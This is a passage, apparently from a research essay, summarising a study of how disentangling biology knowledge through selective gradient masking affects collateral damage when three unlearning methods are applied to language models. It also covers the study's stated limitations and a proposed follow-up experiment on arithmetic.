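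Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt (2026), in *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning*, come closest to this design. They trained six 254-million-parameter models on the same Wikipedia text, using selective gradient masking for 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the training steps. The more masking they used, the further apart the models' representations of biology and other subjects became. They then applied three ordinary unlearning methods to every model, instead of deleting the reserved weights, and compared the damage to other subjects once the loss on biology had risen by 0.4.

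With two of the methods, the damage to the most disentangled models was about a quarter of the damage to the ordinary model. With the third, it was about 1.3 times lower, a difference within the margin of error. This is direct evidence that removal causes more damage when abilities overlap inside a network, since neither the text nor the unlearning method can explain the difference. The measured damage also depends strongly on the method. RMU, which produced one of the two clearest results, had tiny side effects in every model.

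Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that masking may have changed more than the overlap. For example, it also gathers biology into a few weights, which could itself make biology easier to remove. The models started with different amounts of biology knowledge, so the same rise in loss need not mean that they forgot the same amount. Biology is also a body of knowledge rather than an ability like arithmetic. To run the corresponding experiment on arithmetic, researchers would train networks that share it across invoices, physics and programs to different degrees, remove it from invoices alone, and test it in physics and programs.
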